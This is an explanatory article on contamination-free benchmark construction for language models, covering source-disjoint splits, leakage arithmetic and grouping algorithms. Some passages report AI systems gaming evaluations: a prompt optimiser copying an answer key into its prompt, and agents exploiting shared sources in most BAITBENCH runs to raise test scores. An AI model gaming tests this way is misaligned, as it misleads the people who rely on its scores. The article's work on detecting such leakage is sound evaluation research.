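# Contamination-free benchmark construction: keeping training and test sources disjoint in language-model evaluation

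## What does it mean to keep training and test sources apart?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to compare them or follow their progress. The score is informative only if the model did not get its answers by seeing the test beforehand. Machine learning researchers have long guarded against this by dividing data into one part for training and another for testing. This is harder with language models. Benchmark questions often come in clusters from the same web page, code repository or exam paper, so a question in the training part can reveal the answer to a related question in the test part. Models have also been trained on much of the public web before benchmark builders divide their data. Contamination-free benchmark construction covers the methods builders use against both problems.

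For example, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, improved an agent's system prompts, or standing instructions, without changing its underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. An optimiser, also run on a language model, read the agent's attempts at 24 questions and rewrote the prompts several times. The researchers used another 24 questions to pick the best version. The reward measured citation quality from 0 to 1 and was zero if the answer was wrong. The best version gained 0.202 on the questions used to pick it.

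An optimiser that reads questions together with their answers can copy the answers into the prompt, and this one did. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were an answer key to the training questions. So the researchers tested it on 500 questions about 254 other topics. Each question carried a tag for its source article, and they had kept all questions with the same tag together in either the training set or the test set. The reward on the test questions rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 that copied answers could not have produced.

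The training answers contained in the finished prompt explain little of the gap between 0.202 and 0.079. When Lumer and colleagues ran the prompt on those same training questions, it gained only 0.090. They attributed the rest of the gap to luck in picking the best of several candidates on 24 noisily judged questions. Splitting the questions by article gave them a trustworthy number for new topics, but they needed a separate experiment to find out why 0.202 was too high.

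### The terms

The 48 questions the researchers used to tune and pick the prompt are a *learning set*, the data a system is meant to learn from, whether by fine-tuning (further training of the model itself), stored memory or, as here, prompt optimisation. The other 500 questions are the *test set*, the items developers use to score the system, which it should not have learned from. A *source* is what someone made an item from, such as a news article. An *identifier* is a label for a source or item, such as a URL, a repository name or, in this case, the article tag.

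In a *source-disjoint split*, no source contributes items to both the training and test sets. *TRACE* (2025), which describes a model that rates the reliability of web content, uses the term this way. It puts 80% of the sources, with all their articles, into training and divides the rest between validation and testing. The concern was that the model would learn to recognise the publisher and ignore the text.

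*Contamination* means that anything the system learned from contains test items or material that gives away their answers. The term doesn't cover material the system may consult during the test. The research agent could search the article collection while it worked, and its task was to find the right page.

*Memorisation* here means success that depends on having seen the test item or its answer. Storing an answer without using it does not count, as with the unused answer key in the agent's prompt. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) takes up this distinction, which Magar and Schwartz drew, between a model that has stored an item and one whose answer changes because of it. *Transfer* means success on items not seen in learning, through something learned from other items. For example, the agent's optimiser also wrote general rules into the prompt, such as one claim per citation, and those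 carried over to new topics.

Training and test sources must share something for learning to transfer, so keeping them apart means separating them in some chosen respect. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) concerns a system that answers questions about databases and learns from corrections. Such a system could appear to have learned when it had only memorised its corrections, so the researchers wanted a test in which only transfer could produce a gain. They labelled 191 questions with the facts that each answer requires. A question could enter the test set only if each of its facts had come up in at least one learning question and the question itself had not. That left 57 test questions. This design deliberately shares facts between the two sides but keeps questions apart, while Lumer and colleagues kept whole articles apart and shared only the task. Both choices are valid, but a gain in the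 first case shows that the system can reuse facts in new questions, and a gain in the second shows that it can apply what it learned about the task to new articles.

### Two exposures

Before a system uses any learning set, its model goes through *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, on text that the benchmark builder usually cannot inspect or control. GPT-5.4 may well have been trained on some of the articles for the 254 test topics long before Lumer and colleagues sorted them into groups. Test material can therefore enter through either pretraining or the learning set, but a source-disjoint split directly affects only the learning set. It does not undo pretraining on an article that is later moved to the test side.

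Researchers can control their own training data very strictly. In *Rank, Don't Regress*, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a small model to find the link or button that an Urdu instruction refers to on a mobile web page. Before collecting any test pages, they chose their test sites and banned them, including all subdomains, from training. They later used a script to confirm that the training and test data had no web domain in common. These steps did not control the pretraining data of the multilingual model they started with. That probably matters little in their case, because news homepages change within hours and the instructions were new, but it would matter a great deal for questions about a famous novel or an old exam.

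Even the learning material that the builder controls includes more than the training file. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an agent for business data with a hand-written list of synonyms. Five phrases on the list appeared nowhere in the development and validation questions but matched 16 test tasks, which were all the ambiguous questions in the test set, so the phrases could only have come from there. The researchers removed them before the test run but still declined to call the test uncontaminated.

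Outsiders cannot search pretraining data for copied test text because, as Braun notes, developers have stopped disclosing what their training corpora contain. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports removing 14 test candidates that matched training questions once differences in case, punctuation and spacing were ignored, and adds that this check detects neither paraphrases nor pretraining contamination. *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026), which studies a system that answers from stored documents, avoids real text by using invented family trees. It argues that models have already been trained on public text, so every score on such text would need a comparison run without the document store. The problem does not seem to be shrinking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), an audit of benchmark leakage, reports that leakage now affects even models fresh from pretraining.

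### Four things a model may have met

"Seen the test" can mean several things, and they differ in how much work remains between what the model met and the right answer.

A model has the least left to work out when it saw both the test item and its answer in training, because it can simply recall the answer. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), an early call to measure contamination for every benchmark, argues that such exposure completely invalidates the experiment. Xiao and Cheng (2026) measured the effect in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, using results from Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. They took the difference between each model's accuracy on the original wording and on a paraphrase, then subtracted the same difference for the base model, which had not been trained on those items. After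 this subtraction, the models' accuracy was still 0.187, or nearly 19 percentage points, higher on the original wording.

A model trained on a reworded test item still has to recognise the problem in another form, but that may not be hard. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that turned up in candidate training data in Chinese. Some of them asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. They shared almost no word sequences with the benchmark, yet a model could still learn the answer from them. Checks for matching word sequences or identifiers can easily miss such semantic duplicates. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, class paraphrases and translations of a test item with the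 item itself, because keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented exposure to them.

Keeping test questions private does not help when the model has read the pages they were written from. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test written from published case reports. No question ever leaked, but the reports appear in ordinary web crawls. Researchers disagree about whether to call this contamination. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flags an item only if the question itself appears online, on the ground that a page with just the relevant knowledge would not lead to exact memorisation. Specifying what the score is supposed to show resolves much of the disagreement. Reading case reports is a legitimate way to acquire the knowledge for a test of medical knowledge, but if the test measures diagnosis from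 evidence, a report that names the diagnosis gives the answer away and, by the definition above, contaminates the test.

Training on other items of the same kind teaches a model the format and the usual methods, as a training set should, without giving away particular test answers. Xiao and Cheng found no advantage for the original wording of test questions (−0.012) in models trained only on a benchmark's official training questions, though they had just two such models. The training may still have helped, because their measure cancels out any improvement that is equal on the original and reworded questions. Such improvements can be large; in experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that training data from the same domain often helped as much as the test data themselves. A rise in the raw score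 therefore cannot distinguish training on the test data, the most serious exposure, from training on similar items, the most innocent. However, *NLP Evaluation in trouble* points out that a model that has seen a benchmark's training questions can no longer count as succeeding without examples, even if comparison with other models trained on them remains fair.

More serious exposures tend to be easier to detect. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, puts full exposure with answers at the severe end of its own four-level scale and describes it as relatively simple to find, while looser overlap in content is harder to detect and remove.

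### The arithmetic of a contaminated score

How far contamination misleads depends on how many items the model has seen and how much that helped. Let *c* be the share of test items seen, *a* the accuracy on unseen items and *m* the accuracy on seen ones. The reported score is

S = (1 − c)a + cm

If a model correctly answers 60% of unseen items and 95% of seen ones, and it has seen a tenth of the test, its score is S = 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.635. This is 3.5 points above the 0.60 it would score on a clean test. The excess is c(m − a), where c is the fraction of the test the model has seen, m is its accuracy on seen items, and a is its accuracy on unseen items. The excess is zero if the model has seen none of the test or if what it saw did not help.

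The value of *c* depends on what counts as seen. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026), a study of models that write quantum-computing programs, reports that 8.5% of the rows in its test split are exact copies of a training row and another 74.5% are variants of a training instance. So *c* is 0.085 if only exact copies count and about 0.83 if variants count too, though *m* is presumably lower for the variants.

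The formula also holds only if seen and unseen items are equally hard. Suppose the seen tenth consists of easy items, 80% of which the model would have answered correctly without having seen them. Its score on the whole test without contamination would be 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.62, so contamination has added 1.5 points rather than 3.5.

Removing overlapping test items can lower a system's score even when it has memorised none of them. *Our Own Jev* (2026), which describes training models to judge recorded sessions, reports that 56 of its 200 held-out sessions overlapped the training data. On one of the judging questions, a system with no training on any of the sessions scored 83.9% on those 56 and 68.1% on the other 144. Dropping the overlapping sessions would lower its accuracy from about 72.5% to 68.1%, and a careless reader would attribute the whole drop to memorisation. *Correcting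 test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) shows the same problem in simulations, where an estimate that reweights the clean items can recover at best the average score on clean items, which is the wrong number if contamination favours certain items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination does favour certain items, and that the hard items provide most of the information left in a contaminated benchmark.

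A builder can count *c* for the learning set and reduce it to zero. For pretraining, the builder usually knows S but none of the three quantities that determine it.

### Three methods

Source separation puts each source entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that a training question cannot reveal the answer to a test question from the same page. Schema-matched generation writes new items in the same form as an existing set (its fields, question type and answer format) but from different sources, so that the new material stays comparable with the old. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) used this method to create training dialogues in the style of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, by running LoCoMo's official generator on newly sampled scenarios and excluding every released test item.

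Rebalancing resamples or reweights items to reach chosen proportions of labels, topics or difficulty, which whole sources seldom have. Khan and Khan, for instance, capped the number of easy instructions per training page. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* had too few groups of ambiguous questions to divide evenly. Every group in which a term could mean either of two defined metrics went into development and validation, and both groups about undefined concepts went into the test, so the test never exercised the agent's main method for handling ambiguity.

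## Why is a random split of the questions not enough?

The simplest way to make a test set is to shuffle the questions and set aside a fifth of them. This works when the questions are independent of one another, but questions from the same source are not. Someone writing questions from an encyclopedia page about Charles Darwin might ask both who wrote *On the Origin of Species* and which book Darwin published in 1859, and each of these questions contains the other's answer.

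Shuffling usually leaves a test question with a sibling like this in training. Suppose a source has *k* items and each item independently has probability *p* of going into training. A test item has no sibling in training only if the other *k* − 1 items all missed training too, so the probability that it has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^(k − 1)

If a random split puts 80% of items in training, a test item from a source with two items has a 0.80 probability of sharing that source with a training item. For a source with five items, the probability is 0.998. Collecting more data does not lower these probabilities if the new sources have as many items each.

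*Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) reports that in a random split of 23,620 solar cells from an archive, 95.8% of the test devices shared a publication with a training device, and 56.9% had the same description as one. A lookup table, which learns nothing general, reached a mean absolute error of 2.643%. After the researchers removed the duplicate descriptions shared by the two sets, its error rose to 3.793%, the same as always guessing the training median. Even then, 74.9% of the test devices shared a publication with the training set.

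### Repeated questions in three benchmarks

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for overlap between the training and test sets of three popular benchmarks of factual questions. Natural Questions and WebQuestions came from search engines, and TriviaQA from trivia websites. All three had random splits and none contained an exact duplicate, so a search for identical questions would have found no overlap.

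The researchers measured repeated answers and repeated questions separately. For answers, they ignored differences in case, punctuation, articles and spacing, and checked whether any accepted answer to a test question was also an accepted answer to a training question. Paraphrased questions are harder to find automatically, so the researchers took 1,000 test questions from each benchmark and retrieved up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each one. Three expert annotators then judged whether any of these asked the same thing as the test question. Of 100 examples that two annotators each checked, they agreed on 93.

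Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set, and between 28% and 34% had a paraphrase there. TriviaQA had the most repeated answers, which is unsurprising because it accepts almost 14 versions of each answer on average. In a sample of 100 paraphrases, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

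Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on the test questions with a paraphrase in training, those where only the answer recurred, and those with neither. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which retrieves Wikipedia text | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
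| T5-11B, a large model without retrieval | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller model without retrieval | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, which copies a training answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The nearest-neighbour system finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns its answer. It can only give answers that were in training, yet it slightly outscored BART. BART scored 67.6% on repeated questions, which made up 32.5% of the test, so they supplied about 22 of its 26.5 points. The overall score also doesn't show large differences between systems. T5-11B did better than Fusion-in-Decoder on repeated questions but scored 25 points lower when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

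However, the drop from left to right in the table probably exaggerates the effect of repetition. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, appear less often among the questions with no overlap, so those questions may be harder.

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measures this error for classifiers that sort purchase records into categories. On one dataset, a small language model scored 43.8% under a random split. When the researchers kept all records with the same text on the same side of the split and trained again, so that every test item was new, it scored 40.4%. The random split therefore overstated accuracy on new items by 3.4 points. Under the random split, the model had scored 54.0% on records whose item text had occurred in training and 29.6% on the rest. Using 29.6% as the accuracy on new items would have put the overstatement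 at about 14 points. That figure is probably too low because a random split leaves mostly rare, odd items without a copy in training, while a grouped split also holds out common ones.

The size of the drop also depends on the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier lost 8.6 points on the same change of split, so readers cannot correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount. The builder has to split the data again and rerun the systems.

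### Splitting whole articles

Some benchmark builders were already splitting by source rather than by question before 2020. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, about 200 per article. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph, and a system has to find each answer in that paragraph. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development and 10% to the test. If they had shuffled the questions instead, nearly every test paragraph would also have appeared in training, with the answers to other questions about it marked.

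*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) has 185,445 claims for a system to check against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote a claim from a sentence and then altered it by paraphrasing it, negating it, replacing part of it with something similar or dissimilar, or making it more general or more specific. A random split could therefore put a claim in training and its negation in the test. Thorne and colleagues kept each page used to generate claims in exactly one set.

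That rule covers the page a claim came from, but not every page needed to check it. About 12% of the claims had evidence from more than one page. One claim was that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires the page on the riots and the page on Los Angeles County, and the rule allows claims in another set to come from the Los Angeles County page.

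Finding the right unit to split by can be difficult even when researchers are looking for it. GSM-Symbolic is a set of mathematics templates at several difficulty levels, all derived from the same 100 questions in the benchmark GSM8K. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used some templates as a pilot to plan how precise an evaluation on the others would be. It first split the templates separately within each difficulty level, so no template was on both sides. But in each of its 20 splits, between 28 and 37 of the original questions appeared on both sides, because the same question had templates at other levels. The paper then split the data by original question and recomputed everything. One of its corrections, for tests that allow 16 attempts per problem, had looked better under the first split than under the clean one. Part of the difference arose because the pilot now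 had fewer distinct questions (15 instead of about 35), which is a drawback of grouping by question.

### Leakage in the wider literature

Data miners call this kind of error leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available for learning. What is legitimate depends on the model's purpose, so they ask modellers to define that purpose explicitly. This lets their definition cover data whose items are not independent.

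The case of a shared source can be written as a formula. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built artificial datasets in which an item from source *e* has the target value

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

Here *x* is the list of the item's features, *β* is a general rule connecting features to targets, and *b_e* is an offset specific to the source. The offset is unrelated to the features, so no one can predict it for a new source, but a system can learn it just by averaging the targets of training items from the same source. Under a random split, a system scores higher by learning both *β* and *b_e*, even though only *β* helps on new sources. In a language benchmark, the facts and phrases specific to one page correspond to *b_e*. Prasad and colleagues gave such datasets to AI agents and told them to get the best score on a public test. Their judges found that the agents exploited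 the shared sources in 82.5% of runs.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Three of the eight types in their taxonomy matter most for splitting a benchmark:

- **Duplicates.** The same item occurs in both training and test data.
- **Preprocessing before the split.** The researcher uses the whole dataset to fill in missing values, for example, or copies rare items to make them more common and only then divides the data.
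- **Nonindependence.** Training and test items come from the same people or units. One study of tissue images had different images of the same patients on both sides, although its claim was about new patients.

Preprocessing errors can overturn a result. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil war and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One of these papers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. After correction, the advantage of the complex models disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on the usual 0-to-1 accuracy scale in the fourth.

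Fixing one type does not fix the others. Exact duplicates are the easiest to remove because a script can find and delete them. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports an audit of TMMLU+, a multiple-choice test, that found 136 of its 20,160 test items verbatim in another split. Some were in the pool of worked examples, so an evaluator could show a model the same question it was being tested on, along with the answer.

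Related questions can leak information between the training and test sets even when no question is duplicated. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false model output on a set of questions about scientists, with several questions for each person. The researchers' ordinary 80/20 split had no duplicate rows, and they fitted the preprocessing on the training part alone. They still classed it as leakage because the same scientists appeared on both sides, and they based their main claims on a split by person.

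### What remains when the overlap is found late

Researchers who discover shared sources after training can restrict the test to clean items, but there may be very few. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, the study of quantum-computing programs in which about 83% of a 400-row test split copied or varied training rows, is a good example. Each row has a signature, an identifier for the underlying problem. The researchers used it to define four grades of separation, from worst to best:

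- A *verbatim duplicate* has the same prompt and the same reference program as a training row, character for character.
- An *instance variant* has a signature that occurs in training, but with a different combination of circuit family, circuit depth and number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits).
- A *family-clean* row has a signature that is absent from the training data for the two circuit families in the study.
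- An *instance-disjoint* row has a signature that is absent from every training split in the corpus.

The study tested whether a model writes better circuits when it first receives a short plan. On 100 problems from one family, 78% of the model's circuits matched the reference, compared with 55% for a control model that had the same amount of training but no plans. This is a gain of 23 points, with a 95% interval from 13 to 33. But 80 of those problems had signatures that occurred in some training split. On the other 20, the model matched the reference 60% of the time and the control 35%, a gain of 25 points with an interval from 0 to 50.

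With the plan, five more of the 20 circuits matched, and the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The width of this range is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so going from 100 problems to 20 should more than double it, as it did. The researchers reasonably attributed the result to a lack of data and did not treat it as evidence against the plan. Both models also scored over 20 points lower on the unseen problems than on the seen ones, which suggests that overlap raised both scores, though the unseen problems may have been harder.

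The researchers deliberately kept as many unseen problems as they could in the evaluation set, so it was not a random draw from the 400 rows. Their counts are also hard to reconcile. If 83% of the 400 rows are copies or variants, only 68 are left, yet the paper lists 102 rows from that split, across both circuit families, as absent from all training data. Whichever count is right, splitting by signature before training would have let them choose the size of the clean test set instead of taking what was left.

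### When a random split is the right one

Kapoor and Narayanan's rule on nonindependence has an exception for shared origins, which are not leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, state the general principle that the relation between training and validation data should mimic that between the training data and the data expected in use. They recommended splitting by patient. M. A. Little pointed out in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that this advice assumes every prediction in use will be about a person with no earlier observations.

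A system is often used on the same sources it was trained on. A clinic may calibrate a monitor on a patient who then wears it for years. A company may train an assistant on questions about its staff handbook, and next month's questions will be about the same handbook. Holding out whole chapters would then underrate the assistant, because employees will only ask it about chapters it has learned from.

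Even so, a random split is right only if sources recur in use about as often as they do in the split. The purchasing data in *Spend Classification Without Leakage* allow a check, because a business does buy the same things again. The small language model scored 43.8% under the random split, 40.4% under a split by time and 32.6% under a split by supplier. Its accuracy on seen and new items implies that about 58% of the random test records had item text from training, compared with about 51% under the split by time. The right figure depends on whether the buyer expects familiar purchases, later purchases or new suppliers.

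The same is true of the benchmarks that Lewis and colleagues examined. People type the same questions into search engines, so a company deciding whether to use Fusion-in-Decoder for search might reasonably care about its 51.4% score. But researchers usually cite benchmark scores as evidence that a system can answer questions it has not been taught, and a random split gives the wrong number for that purpose.

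## How are training and test data separated by source?

When every question comes from a single article, as in SQuAD, a builder can simply shuffle the articles instead of the questions. Many benchmarks are messier. A question may draw on several pages, one page may appear under several addresses, and a chain of shared pages may connect two questions that have no page in common. The usual procedure has six steps:

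1. Choose the unit that must not appear on both sides, such as a page, site, document, repository, entity or topic.
2. Normalise the identifiers, so that each unit has only one name.
3. Link items that share an identifier.
4. Find the connected components, which are groups of items joined by links, either directly or through other items.
5. Assign each component whole to the learning set or the test set.
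6. Confirm that the two sides have no identifier in common.

Choosing the unit is the hardest of these because it determines what the score means. But its effects are easier to see after the rest is explained, so we will assume for now that the unit is a web page.

### One name for each page

Most web pages have more than one URL. A script that compares raw URLs would treat these as separate sources and could put the same page in both the training and test sets. So the builder first rewrites every URL in a standard form.

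| What varies | What the script does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects from old or shortened links | Follows them and keeps the final address | Dead articles often redirect to the site's front page, which gives unrelated questions the same source |
| Tracking parameters, which record where a visitor came from | Deletes them | Some sites put the article number in the same part of the URL, and deleting that merges the whole site |
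| Mobile copies | Replaces the mobile host name with the main one | Sites follow different patterns, so one rule does not fit all |
| Archived copies | Extracts the original address, which web archives usually include in their own | The archived text may differ from the live page |
| Versions of a paper | Removes the version number and looks up whether a preprint also has a journal DOI | The two identifiers may look nothing alike, so a missing record leaves the versions apart |

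If the script fails to notice that two addresses lead to the same page, that page can end up in both the training and test sets. Wrongly merging two different pages causes no leak, but it gives the builder less freedom in dividing the questions, and one bad rule can merge thousands of pages. It therefore makes sense to merge in doubtful cases and then check the largest groups by hand. The builder should also keep the original URLs, because any later fix to the rules means running everything again.

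Separating data by identifier can fail when the same item has more than one identifier. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) identifies chess positions by FEN, a one-line text code for the state of a game. A full FEN includes move counters, so if a script leaves them in, it counts the same position reached on move 12 and on move 14 as two different positions.

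### From shared pages to components

Suppose a small benchmark has six questions, and a script has already normalised the addresses of the pages they rely on.

| Question | Pages | Component |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | u1, u2 | A |
| q2 | u2, u3 | A |
| q3 | u4 | B |
| q4 | u3 | A |
| q5 | u5, u6 | C |
| q6 | u6 | C |

To find the components, the script starts with each question in its own group. It then goes through the pages one at a time and merges all the groups in which a page occurs. Page u2 merges q1 with q2. Page u3 occurs in q2 and q4, so q4 joins them. Page u6 merges q5 with q6. The remaining pages occur only once and change nothing, which leaves {q1, q2, q4}, {q3} and {q5, q6}. The script reads each of the nine entries in the "Pages" column once and never compares questions in pairs, so it stays fast even for millions of questions.

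Questions q1 and q4 have no page in common, but they have to go in the same set because q2 shares a page with each of them. If q1 went into the learning set and q4 into the test set, q2 would share a page with a question in the other set wherever it was placed.

If a builder ignores the pages, there are 15 ways to pick two of the six questions for the test. Only one, {q5, q6}, is free of leaks. If the test consisted of q2 and q6, for instance, the system could learn about u2 from q1, u3 from q4 and u6 from q5, so both test questions would be contaminated.

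Grouping the six questions by the first page listed for each does not help here, because all six first pages are different and the result is the same as a split by question. FEVER's split by the page behind each claim had a milder version of this problem.

Keeping components whole also limits the possible sizes of the test set. In the example, a test set of two questions has to be {q5, q6}. Real datasets usually have enough small components that this doesn't matter much.

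For the final check, let U(L) be the set of all identifiers in the learning set and U(T) the set of all identifiers in the test set. The split is source-disjoint if

U(L) ∩ U(T) = ∅

If q5 and q6 form the test set, U(L) is {u1, u2, u3, u4} and U(T) is {u5, u6}, so the intersection is empty. Correct components guarantee this, but the check also catches mistakes made outside the algorithm, such as adding training data after the split or exporting an old file. It should therefore run on the final training and evaluation files. Questions without a URL need separate handling, because a script that skips empty fields will never find an overlap for them, and one that treats "empty" as an identifier will merge them all.

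Adding questions later can also undo the split. A new question that cites both u1 and u5 would connect the training and test sets, so the builder has to leave it out or divide the data again.

In *WebWorld*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write interactive web pages and tested them on HTMLBench-400. Because this benchmark and their training pipeline have a common origin, they checked five things for overlap: the items, the prompt templates, the test cases, the scripted actions that probe a page, and the routines that repair it. For the items, they compared identifiers and hashes of the prompts (short codes that are the same whenever the text is the same) and found no matches.

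Beyond the item check, Wu and colleagues' argument that the training and test data are separate depends mostly on how each was produced. For example, a separate team wrote the benchmark's 6,000 test cases, and the training process had no access to them. Wu and colleagues conclude that any gain on the benchmark reflects transfer rather than leakage. The item check can't fully support that conclusion, because changing one comma in a prompt changes its hash, so the check would miss a near-copy.

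### When one page joins everything

Now suppose q1, q3 and q5 also cite u7, a general encyclopedia page. This page connects all three components, so the six questions form a single component and no split is possible. A real benchmark can easily have such a page, because question writers tend to reuse the same reference works.

Components can also merge without any one popular page. Suppose links occur at random and each item has *c* links on average. In a large dataset, the largest component contains a negligible share of the items as long as *c* is below 1. Above 1, it contains a share *S* given by

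S = 1 − e^(−cS)

This is 58% of all items for *c* = 1.5 and 94% for *c* = 3. The threshold is only a rough guide because real links cluster, but it explains why a split that worked well can become impossible after the builder adds one more kind of identifier.

One option is to ignore u7 when linking questions, which restores the original three components. This is reasonable if u7 only provides background, but if it contains answers, the leak returns. Treating each section of u7 as a separate source is more precise, but the builder then has to record which section each question uses, and a neighbouring section may still reveal an answer.

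Deleting questions also works. Removing q1 splits the other five into {q2, q4} and {q3, q5, q6}, so one deletion is enough here. But questions that connect components tend to draw on several pages, so a benchmark without them tests less reasoning across sources.

The builder can also put the giant component into the learning set and test on the rest. This keeps every question, and the two sets share no pages, but the test covers only pages that few other questions use, which may make it unrepresentative. If the builder can tell answer pages from background pages, ignoring the background pages is probably the easiest remedy.

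### Links based on similarity

Some items have no source to compare, but they can be separated by similarity instead. For *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had language models write over 12,000 tasks in which an agent operates one of 200 software applications. Another language model then rated the similarity of pairs of tasks from 1 to 8. A rating of 4 meant that knowing how to do one task would directly help with the other. Higher ratings were for rewordings, duplicates and tasks contained in one another. The researchers linked any two tasks rated 4 or higher and put each group of tasks connected by links entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A final check found no links between the two sets.

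The researchers compared only tasks for the same application, which took 434,699 comparisons instead of the roughly 75 million needed to compare every pair. The model flagged 2,847 pairs, or 0.65%. Linking these pairs produced 10,618 components, of which 94.3% were single tasks. The other 600 or so contained about 2,200 tasks, or three to four each on average. The 9,720 training tasks and 2,500 test tasks averaged about 0.47 links each, well below the level at which random links would produce a giant component.

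The training and test tasks still shared the software and much of the routine of using it. The rating was 3 in 98.2% of comparisons, meaning the tasks had some steps in common but different goals. If the researchers had set the threshold at 3, nearly all the tasks for each application would have formed one component, and they would have had to hold out entire applications. Because they compared tasks only within an application, two almost identical spreadsheet tasks, one in Excel and one in LibreOffice Calc, could still be split between training and test.

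These links are less certain than a shared URL because they rely on a model's judgments. Aggarwal and colleagues checked some of these judgments by hand and found that the model missed very few real overlaps. The last pass cannot catch those misses, because it covers only the links that the model made.

The paper also gives two accounts of how components were assigned. The main text describes random assignment, but the appendix describes assigning the largest components first, each to the side furthest from its target size. The difference could matter because, if the script followed the appendix and measured distance from the target in number of tasks, every component with more than one task would have gone into training, and the test would contain only tasks unlike any other task.

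### Dividing the material before writing the questions

It is often easier to divide the source material before turning it into questions. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SKT* with agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. They made 4,000 training tasks from 2,000 public skills and built SkillEval, a 100-task benchmark, from a separate pool of skills. No skill was in both pools, though two skills with different names can teach much the same thing.

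Both sets of tasks came from the same pipeline, however, and in the main comparison the agents were also trained and tested in the same software environment. In all four combinations of model and environment, training raised scores more on SkillEval (by 10 to 19 points) than on any of the three outside benchmarks. Familiarity with the pipeline's style of task might explain some of the difference, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison can't show whether it does.

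Chess training and test sets can share games even when they share no positions. S I and colleagues trained a language model to work with a chess engine on six tasks, such as predicting a human player's next move. They confirmed that no position from either training stage occurred in any test set. They did not separate the games, so a test position could be one move away from a training position. For an internal split of 5 million positions, they did keep all positions from the same game together.

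Splitting by game has the opposite weakness, because many games share opening positions, so the same position can appear in both training and test data. S I and colleagues say that an earlier split by player and game keeps the positions in one of their test sets separate from the training positions. That split cannot guarantee this, so the separation depends entirely on the direct comparison of positions. They also extend their guarantee to the data used to fine-tune the base model, but the check they describe covers only their own two training stages. The training and test data still shared openings and the same chess engine.

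In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the training and test tasks much more similar. One agent practises on a training version of a task and writes a skill for it, and another agent then uses that skill on the test version. The two versions have different filenames and data, and sometimes different subject areas, but the same structure and form of output. This similarity suits the claim that the skill will help with the next task of the same kind.

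An agent that can open files could still read the test, so the researchers blocked every action outside the agent's working folder. Their filter checked each file path both as written and after following symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. This is the same precaution as following redirects before comparing URLs.

### Why stored memory needs another check

A fixed learning set needs checking only once, before training. A single leaked item is a much greater risk in a system that also looks up stored items during the test. One leaked example among 20,000 may have little effect on a model trained on all of them, but a memory system searches for the stored item most similar to the current question and is likely to retrieve a leaked copy of it.

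The memory may also change after the split. Suppose the test questions are q5 and q6, and the agent saves notes after answering each one. After q5, its memory contains notes on u6, which it can retrieve for q6. This leak runs from one test question to another, so it can occur even though the learning and test sets have no page in common. To prevent it, the builder can freeze the memory during the test or make the search skip anything from the current question's component. Such reuse may be legitimate if the aim is to measure learning during use, but the score then depends on the order of the questions.

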